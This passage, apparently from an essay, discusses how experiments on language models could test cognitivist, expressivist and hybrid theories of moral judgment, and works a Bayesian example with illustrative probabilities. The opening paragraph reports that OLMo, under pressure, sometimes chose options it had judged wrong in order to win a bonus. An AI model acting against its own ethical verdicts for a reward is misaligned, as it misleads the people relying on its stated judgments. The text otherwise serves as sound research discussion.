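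In 19% of the scenarios where OLMo was at least sometimes tempted, it usually took an option it had judged wrong, compared with 10% of the versions without the pressure. Meta's model built from the Llama-3.1 weights also acted against its own judgments, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same weights in its own way, showed no detectable gap between its judgments and its choices. So whether a model acts on its verdicts depends partly on its later training.

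An internalist might say that OLMo was motivated to be honest but wanted the bonus more. The models also reasoned before giving a verdict but had to choose an action immediately. When Reblitz-Richardson let them think about the stakes first, their choices moved back towards their verdicts. This deliberation may not have been specifically moral, though, because it moved OLMo towards following a written rule even in cases where doing so would harm someone.

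That study did not change any judgment internally. *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) did steer models' choices internally. The models played characters such as Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and must decide how much to return, and first read about the character's earlier good, neutral or bad conduct. La Cava and Tagarelli computed a direction from the difference between good and neutral histories. Steering along it shifted choices both ways, and by more than steering along a direction for histories that were favourable but not moral, which is the right kind of control. However, the direction represents what sort of person Alex is, not whether keeping the money is wrong, and a model could use it just to keep the character consistent.

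### Moral sentences inside other sentences

Expressivists have to explain what "stealing is wrong" means when nobody is asserting it, as in the Frege-Geach problem, and how thinking that something is not wrong differs from having no opinion. Researchers can look for both distinctions inside a model. They would need one probe for *content*, which detects that a sentence concerns the wrongness of stealing, and another for *endorsement*, which detects that the speaker accepts the claim. The expected readings are the same on any theory that can explain ordinary moral reasoning:

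| Sentence | Content probe | Endorsement probe |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing is wrong. | Present | Accepts |
| Stealing is not wrong. | Present | Rejects |
| If stealing is wrong, getting your brother to steal is wrong. | Present | Neither |
| I can't decide whether stealing is wrong. | Present | Neither |

Cognitivists and quasi-realists should both expect the result in the third row, but early emotivists should not. The second row separates cognitivists only from quasi-realists like Blackburn, who would not be surprised if "not" worked differently in moral and factual sentences.

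Stealing is a bad example for the experiment. The model presumably accepts that stealing is wrong, so the endorsement probe might respond to that acceptance even when the words are in an "if" clause. A better example would use something few people condemn, such as "If whistling is wrong, getting your brother to whistle is wrong."

Researchers could test whether a model separates "not wrong" from "undecided" by describing three people to it. Mia thinks that eating meat is wrong, Noah has concluded that it isn't, and Lena hasn't made up her mind. Neither Noah nor Lena disapproves, so a signal for disapproval alone wouldn't distinguish them. But if someone says "Tom did wrong by eating that steak", Noah should disagree, and Lena should neither agree nor disagree. A model that predicts both replies must somehow distinguish the two states of mind.

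Forced answers can hide this distinction. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models proposals about 14 dilemmas, worded as either "They should do it" or "They should not do it". Four small models agreed with "They should do it" 24% of the time but disagreed with "They should not do it" 77% of the time. This could be coherent, because someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required will reject both. But human coders found that only one of 198 responses explicitly called the action permissible. Counting every "disagree" with a prohibition as support overstated endorsement by 38%. A language model was a poor substitute for the human coders because it coded abstentions as verdicts.

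A model's opening "yes" or "no" can mislead researchers about its moral judgment. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models about moral stories in six languages. If "yes" is read as "it was wrong", the opening word disagreed with the full sentence in 3.3% of replies to questions like "Was what Finn did wrong?" and 31.3% of replies to questions like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The underlying judgments changed little between the two phrasings, so researchers should read the whole sentence. They should also record "both sides" and "no position" separately.

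Experiments on internal signals have mostly used factual sentences. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified negated ones almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, although the problem disappeared in the middle layers. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes generalized to sentences with "and" but less well to sentences with "or". So if a probe failed on "stealing is not wrong", a cognitivist could reasonably ask whether it also failed on "Paris is not in Spain" at the same layer.

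If the test succeeded, an emotivist could still say that the model had merely copied the way people reason, but that would not explain why people reason that way.

### What makes a verdict change

Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, including what other people tell us. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives the example of Luc, who asks someone he regards as a geography expert where Tartu is, and believes her when she says Estonia. This seems sensible. It would seem odder if Luc came to believe that eating meat is wrong just because a friend told him so, without wanting to know why.

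Expressivists can explain this by saying that learning that someone else disapproves of meat doesn't by itself make Luc disapprove of it. They can also explain why new facts change moral verdicts, since people's attitudes depend on what they believe about the situation. If Luc learns how farmers keep pigs, he may start to disapprove. So expressivists should expect moral verdicts to respond to facts and to testimony about facts, but less to moral testimony once the facts are fixed. Cognitivists who think that moral beliefs work like other beliefs should expect moral testimony to affect verdicts too.

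The procedure in *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) would suit this test. A model estimates the probability of a claim, then estimates it again after reading one extra sentence, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In all 15 set-ups, the estimates moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of them, hearsay clearly moved the estimates less, with a difference of 2 to 9 points. Jhang used only descriptive claims, but the dataset they came from has a section on social norms.

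A moral version would need three kinds of extra sentence. Suppose the claim is that Ann acted wrongly by taking a bicycle. One sentence gives a new fact ("the owner had lent it to her"), another gives testimony about that fact ("a neighbour says the owner had lent it to her"), and a third gives moral testimony ("an ethicist who knows the whole story says she did nothing wrong"). When testing moral testimony, the prompt must already contain all the relevant facts. Otherwise the model may infer that the ethicist knows about the loan, and change its verdict because of the loan rather than the ethicist's moral opinion. The moral and factual claims should also start at similar probabilities, since an estimate of 99% has almost no room to rise.

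Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, have compared testimony on moral and factual questions. When nine experts supposedly agreed on a wrong answer, the models gave that answer 64% of the time on moral questions from ETHICS, but only 37% and 39% of the time on two sets of factual ones. At first sight this is the opposite of what expressivists should expect. But the models were also less accurate on the moral questions to begin with, so they would have given more of the wrong answers anyway. It helps to compare the experts with other language models:

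| Questions | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral (ETHICS) | 0.639 | 0.387 | 0.252 |
| Factual, reading a passage | 0.365 | 0.160 | 0.205 |
| Factual, several steps of reasoning | 0.390 | 0.155 | 0.235 |

The word "experts" made nearly the same difference in all three. This seems to slightly favor cognitivists over expressivists, but a model that has learned to defer to experts on every question would produce the same numbers.

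Emotional cues are a useful test because a change of mood is not evidence about morals or geography. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, such cues shifted the moral ratings of less capable models more than those of more capable ones. Researchers could put the same cues before factual questions. If only the moral verdicts shifted, that would suggest they depend on something factual verdicts don't. If both shifted, the cues might just be disrupting the models' answers in general.

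Cognitivists, who think that moral judgments are beliefs, have good replies if models discount moral testimony. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that we are suspicious of moral deference because it usually means deferring to someone who is no better placed than we are. Hills (2013) discusses several other explanations in *Moral Testimony*, such as that we should try to understand moral questions for ourselves. Cognitivists can accept either kind of explanation. If models trust moral testimony fully, expressivists can reply that people often adopt the attitudes of those they admire, including their tastes in music.

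### Whether somebody must be mistaken

Researchers could describe a disagreement to a model and ask whether one side has to be mistaken. In a moral dispute, Jones might say that lying to a dying relative is wrong and Smith that it isn't, though they agree on all the ordinary facts. Researchers could ask the same question about factual disputes, such as whether a metal melts below a certain temperature, and about matters of taste, such as whether a film is dull.

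It is tempting to think that cognitivists expect the answer "yes" and expressivists "no". But an expressivist who accepts minimal truth and ordinary logic can argue as follows:

1. Either the lie is wrong or it is not.
2. If it is wrong, what Smith says is false.
3. If it is not wrong, what Jones says is false.
4. So one of them has said something false.

She can accept this even if she hasn't decided who is right. The theory in most trouble is simple subjectivism, a kind of cognitivism. Simple subjectivists think Jones is saying "I disapprove of the lie" and Smith is saying "I don't", and both statements can be true. Expressivists avoid this problem because they think Jones and Smith are expressing conflicting attitudes rather than describing their own attitudes.

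The same argument works for the dull film, yet many people would hesitate to call either critic mistaken. The test may therefore show how far people or models treat a subject as objective, which is closer to what Wright's marks of realism test than to whether moral judgments are beliefs. A model's answers may also reflect training not to take sides on sensitive topics. Such a model may answer that neither person is mistaken about abortion but that someone is mistaken about a melting point. To check for this, researchers should include equally sensitive factual questions, such as whether a popular diet works.

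The answers people can choose from also matter. Theriault and colleagues describe earlier studies that made people call a moral claim either true, false or an opinion. Their own study instead let people rate separately how much each claim was about facts, morals and preferences, because people may think a moral claim is partly about each.

An expressivist can use the four-step argument above to explain why a model always outputs "someone is mistaken", and a realist can attribute a model's never doing so to training in tact, so neither would have to give up much.

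### When a judgment is both a belief and an attitude

*Hybrid theorists* think that a moral judgment involves both a belief and a practical attitude. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Ridge's original version, on which someone who says "lying is wrong" expresses both disapproval of actions that have a certain property and the belief that lying has it. The property varies from person to person. For a utilitarian it might be failing to produce the most happiness, and for a Kantian, failing to respect people's autonomy.

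Johnson (2022) argues in *A Hybrid Theory of Ethical Thought and Discourse* that ethical judgments combine moral beliefs with emotionally charged, motivating states. On this view, they serve both to track the morally important features of a situation and to coordinate people's behaviour around them. If so, connections with evidence and with action are both part of what makes something an ethical judgment.

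Hybrid theorists should expect mixed results, such as a remainder that lies between descriptions and commands, or verdicts that respond to evidence and also change choices. This makes their theories hard to refute unless they say in advance what sort of mixture they expect. Ridge's version allows a fairly specific prediction about a model playing a utilitarian who condemns a lie because it will make people unhappy. Evidence that the lie will make people happier should change the belief about its effects and reverse the verdict, but leave the disapproval of causing unhappiness unchanged. If researchers instead weakened that disapproval, the verdict should change while the belief stayed the same. Two components that behave like this would be much better evidence for a hybrid theory than a result halfway between what the other two theories predict.

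Averages can also make moral judgments look like part command and part description when none of them is. If a model represents half of its moral sentences close to commands and half close to descriptions, their average falls in the middle, where there are no sentences. Researchers should look at individual sentences before concluding that each judgment has two parts.

### Which tests to run first

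The best tests examine the features that each side uses to explain what makes a state of mind a moral judgment. The action test comes first because researchers change the judgment itself and see whether it has the practical role that expressivists consider essential. The evidence test comes second. Researchers use it to check whether verdicts depend on their subject matter as beliefs do, but expressivists also expect much of that dependence, and people's distrust of moral testimony has many possible explanations.

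The remainder test is more exploratory. A resemblance between moral claims and commands would be interesting, but two states can have similar activations and still function differently. The embedding test poses a problem for early emotivists but does little to separate cognitivists from quasi-realists. The disagreement test comes last because quasi-realists can derive the "realist" answer from logic alone.

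| Rank | Test | Nearest experiments on models | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action | Reblitz-Richardson compared verdicts with choices; La Cava and Tagarelli steered choices | Steering the moral judgment itself |
| 2 | Evidence | Bajaj and Tiganj varied testimony; Jhang varied new facts and hearsay | Moral testimony with all the facts fixed |
| 3 | Remainder | Ying and colleagues removed shared truth directions | Comparison with commands, plans and preferences |
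| 4 | Embedding | Elkins and Chun tested negation in moral answers; Poulis and colleagues tested it inside models | Internal signals for moral negations and conditionals |
| 5 | Disagreement | None of the experiments in the rows above | The whole test |

Running the action and evidence tests on the same judgments would be better still. Suppose steering can stop a model's verdicts on lying from responding to new facts while they still guide its choices, and a different intervention can stop them from guiding its choices while they still respond to new facts. Researchers could then test which of the two altered states the model still uses when it calls a lie wrong, argues about it and blames the liar. An expressivist should expect the model to use the state that guides choices, while a cognitivist who explains moral content by tracking should expect it to use the one that responds to facts.

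## Score a finding: a worked example

Suppose Ruth learns that a model uses the same signal of assent for moral and factual claims, and wants to know how far this should change her mind about moral judgment. She starts with probabilities of 0.5 for cognitivism, 0.4 for quasi-realism and 0.1 for early emotivism, and ignores other views to keep the arithmetic simple. These probabilities are illustrative, as are all those below except the survey results.

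### A shared signal of assent

Ruth first asks how probable the shared signal was on each theory. She thinks cognitivists and quasi-realists should both have expected it, and early emotivists should have been surprised. She multiplies each theory's starting probability by the probability of the finding on that theory, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.82, so that the results add up to 1.

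| Theory | Starting probability (illustrative) | Probability of the finding (illustrative) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitivism | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Quasi-realism | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Early emotivism | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Early emotivism loses more than half its probability. The likelihood ratio between cognitivism and quasi-realism is 0.9/0.85, about 1.06, so the finding barely changes their relative odds.

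Ruth may still have lowered emotivism's probability too much. If she gave it only 0.1 at first because of how people talk about right and wrong, she shouldn't count that talk again when a model imitates it. If she therefore raises the 0.3 to 0.8, the new probabilities are 0.52, 0.39 and 0.09, close to where she started.

### A remainder closer to commands

Now suppose that researchers run the remainder test and find that what is left of moral claims without the signal of assent is closer to commands than to descriptions. Ruth gives this result a probability of 0.3 on cognitivism, 0.6 on quasi-realism and 0.7 on early emotivism. When she updates the new probabilities in the table, quasi-realism is now ahead at about 0.57, with cognitivism at 0.38 and early emotivism at 0.06 (the total exceeds 1 because of rounding).

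That lead depends heavily on the 0.3. A cognitivist may say that beliefs about what to do are bound to resemble decisions, so the result was not so surprising. Here is what happens if Ruth changes only that number:

| Probability of the second result on cognitivism (illustrative) | Cognitivism | Quasi-realism | Early emotivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
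| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

If the probability is 0.5, cognitivism is ahead again, and if it is 0.6, the result favors neither of the two main theories. No theory of moral judgment specifies this probability, and two reasonable people could easily disagree about it by this much.

If Ruth raises the probability that cognitivism gives the result, finding the resemblance counts less against cognitivism, but failing to find it also counts less in its favour. At 0.3, cognitivism gives a probability of 0.7 to the resemblance not being found, while quasi-realism gives 0.4, so a failure to find it would favour cognitivism by a ratio of 1.75. If she raises the 0.3 to 0.5, that ratio falls to 1.25.

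Ruth's starting probabilities matter too. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 69% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards cognitivism, and 21% noncognitivism. Suppose someone uses these shares as starting probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. He divides the noncognitivist share between quasi-realism and emotivism in the same proportion as Ruth, and uses her original likelihoods. After both findings, he gives cognitivism a probability of 0.67 and quasi-realism 0.30. He and Ruth favour different theories even though they agree about the strength of the evidence.

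### Allowing for the gap between models and people

So far Ruth has treated the second result as if researchers had found it in people. But it might reflect only patterns in the training text, or something peculiar to the model. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, offer a simple way to allow for this. They model an instrument as either fully reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive report at a fixed rate whatever the truth is.

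Suppose there is a probability of 0.3 that the result reflects speakers' psychology. Otherwise, the model produces it with a probability of 0.5 whichever theory is true. The probability of the second result is then

- on cognitivism: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.44
- on quasi-realism: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.53

The ratio in favour of quasi-realism falls from 2 to 0.53/0.44, or about 1.2. If Ruth applies this discount only to the second result, she ends up with 0.50 for cognitivism, 0.46 for quasi-realism and 0.04 for emotivism. The discount removes quasi-realism's lead even though she hasn't changed what she thinks about cognitivism.

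The ratio depends on the 0.5, the assumed chance that an unreliable model would produce the result. Moral claims often appear near instructions, as in lists of rules, and a model might represent the two as similar just for that reason. If an unreliable model would produce the result 90% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.1. At 10%, it is about 1.6. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) notes that Bovens and Hartmann consider only instruments that are perfectly reliable or fully random, whereas Claveau treats unreliability as a consistent bias. Bias seems the more realistic worry for language models, since several models trained on similar text may all give the same misleading result.

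### Whether quasi-realists predicted the overlap

Cognitivists may object that the first table treats quasi-realism too generously. If moral judgments are beliefs, we would expect them to share a signal with other beliefs. Quasi-realists can expect the same only because they have added a minimal theory of truth, a thin sense of "belief" and an account of conditionals. According to *Quasirealism as Semantic Dispensability*, expressivists adopted minimalism about truth so that they could "better accommodate the linguistic data". Prinz finds it surprising that noncognitivists need "elaborate logics" to explain why moral judgments take the form of statements.

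Huemer, in *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, makes the objection more general. We can say "I wonder whether abortion is wrong", but not "I wonder whether please pass the salt". Moral sentences fit everywhere that factual ones do, such as after "if", "believe" and "it's possible that". Huemer thinks it would be an "incredible coincidence" if all these expressions had a second meaning for ethics. This objection is strong against anyone who explains the expressions one at a time, but weaker against Gibbard, whose pairs of worlds and norms give "not", "and", "or" and "if" the same meaning in moral and factual sentences.

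The objection assumes that a theory gets more support from predicting a finding than from accommodating it, and philosophers of science have long disagreed about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that William Whewell thought a theory that correctly predicted something surprising must be true, while John Stuart Mill thought such successes should impress only the ignorant. Data can support a theory that was built to fit them, though some later philosophers went further than Whewell and denied this. For example, a teacher who calculates a class's average score from the list of scores builds her claim to fit the data, and the data strongly support it.

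Most recent proposals are more modest and treat successful prediction as a sign of some other virtue, such as a reliable method for forming theories. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober discuss theories that fit existing data so closely that they include its accidents and do badly on new data. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when scientists fail to guard against such overfitting.

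John Worrall's version suits the cognitivist best. Seen from Earth, planets sometimes appear to reverse direction. On Copernicus's theory, this follows from the central idea that Earth is a planet going round the sun, and so sometimes passes the others. Ptolemy's followers could get the same result only by adding smaller circles to the planets' paths and adjusting them to fit. Worrall concludes that the reversals supported Copernicus's theory outright, but supported Ptolemy's only if there were independent reasons to accept its central idea. A cognitivist can say that the shared signal follows from the central idea of cognitivism, while quasi-realists can get it only by adding minimal truth and minimal belief, as Ptolemy's followers added circles.

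The quasi-realist can answer that Blackburn and Gibbard published their main proposals in 1984 and 1990, long before anyone could probe a large language model, so they can't have designed them to fit the results. Dellsén (2025) explains in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that most philosophers now ask whether a theorist used the data in building the theory, not which came first. For example, astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit before Einstein explained it, but it still counts as a prediction of general relativity if Einstein did not use it to build the theory. By this standard, too, quasi-realists predicted the overlap in models. Worrall would also count it as a prediction if other data had already fixed the details of their theory.

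But those other data were facts about how people talk, and the models learned from that talk. Mario Alai suggests that a prediction carries special weight only if the result was improbable beforehand and different in kind from the data used to build the theory. The overlap barely meets either condition, so quasi-realists deserve little credit for predicting it. Cognitivists deserve little more, since they also knew how people talk. A likelihood ratio close to 1 therefore still seems right.

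The cognitivist's complaint can also affect quasi-realism's starting probability. Colin Howson argued that prediction often seems superior because theories that accommodate data start out less probable. Noncognitivism leaves open how words like "true" and "if" work in ethics. Quasi-realism fills in those details, so it can't be more probable than noncognitivism in general, and each added detail could be wrong. If Ruth finds the details contrived, she should lower quasi-realism's starting probability. If she started with 0.7 for cognitivism, 0.2 for quasi-realism and 0.1 for emotivism, and kept her original likelihoods for the two findings, cognitivism would end up ahead of quasi-realism by 0.61 to 0.33. She shouldn't also lower the 0.85 for the same reason, because that would count the fault twice.

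She should apply the same standard to cognitivists, who need their own additions to explain why people tend to act on their moral judgments. Those additions lower the starting probability of the versions of cognitivism that include them.

An addition is also less suspicious if we can test it separately. Wilhelm explained the declarative form of moral sentences by suggesting that people resist open attempts to influence them. In *Can non-cognitivists explain the assertoric form of moral judgments?*, Prinz points to a study of consumers in which likeable people became more persuasive when they were open about wanting to persuade. Prinz suggests that much moral talk is aimed at people who already agree, and may express the speaker's identity. Experiments could compare these explanations. Prinz still favors cognitivism, but grants that "the case is far from closed".

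### Mistakes that distort the result

Ruth can multiply likelihood ratios from two tests only if, on each theory, the result of one doesn't affect the probability of the other's result. Tests on the same model often break this rule, because a model that misrepresents speakers in one test probably does so in the other. Bovens and Hartmann show that a second positive result from the same instrument can even reduce the support for a hypothesis.

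Suppose that two tests each have a probability of 0.3 of a positive result on quasi-realism and 0.1 on cognitivism, if the model reflects speakers, and keep the discount from before. One positive result gives a ratio of 0.44/0.38, or about 1.16, in favour of quasi-realism. Multiplying for two gives about 1.34. But if the model reflects speakers in both tests or in neither, the correct ratio is

(0.3 × 0.3² + 0.7 × 0.5²) / (0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.5²) = 0.202/0.178 ≈ 1.13

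The second positive result has slightly weakened the case. Both theories made positive results unlikely in speakers, so getting two suggests that the model isn't reflecting speakers at all. Treating findings as separate can also understate the evidence. If Ruth discounts both of her own findings, the ratio in favour of quasi-realism is about 1.18 when she treats them as separate and 1.28 when she treats the model as reliable in both or in neither.

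Another mistake is to choose the likelihoods after seeing the data. In one experiment by Goodwin and Darley, 62% of people called moral statements "an opinion or attitude" rather than true or false. Researchers took such answers to show that people are subjectivists, and therefore cognitivists, but Pölzler and Wright (2020), in *An empirical argument against moral non-cognitivism*, point out that one could equally take them to show noncognitivism. Anyone who picks a reading after seeing the answers can make them support either side.

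Pölzler and Wright instead began by arguing that noncognitivists should expect competent speakers, after some reflection, to find that moral sentences are not meant to represent how things morally are. Most participants in their study did not find this. The prediction assumes that speakers' intuitions determine what moral words mean. A noncognitivist may well reject that assumption, but she should say so before she sees the results.

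Researchers who study models have many more choices to make, including the layer, task and prompt, which all mattered in the experiments by Poulis and colleagues. Suppose a team tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a misleading resemblance between moral claims and commands. The chance of at least one such resemblance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a team that reports only its best layer still has much weaker evidence than it seems to have. The team should choose the layer, sentences and prompt in advance, or use separate data to choose them, and write down the likelihoods before running the test. Dellsén also warns that researchers who have made a prediction have a motive to manipulate the data to match it, which they lack if they collected the data before forming the theory.

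Finally, support for cognitivism is easy to mistake for support for realism over error theory. Suppose Ruth splits her 0.5 for cognitivism into 0.3 for realism and 0.2 for error theory and subjectivism together. A finding then favours every form of cognitivism over noncognitivism by a ratio of 3.

| View | Before (illustrative) | After |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Error theory and subjectivism | 0.20 | 0.30 |
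| Noncognitivism | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Realism becomes more probable, because realists are cognitivists. But error theory and subjectivism become more probable by the same factor, so the odds between them and realism remain 3 to 2. Ruth is now 75% confident that moral judgments are beliefs, and still thinks realism is probably false.
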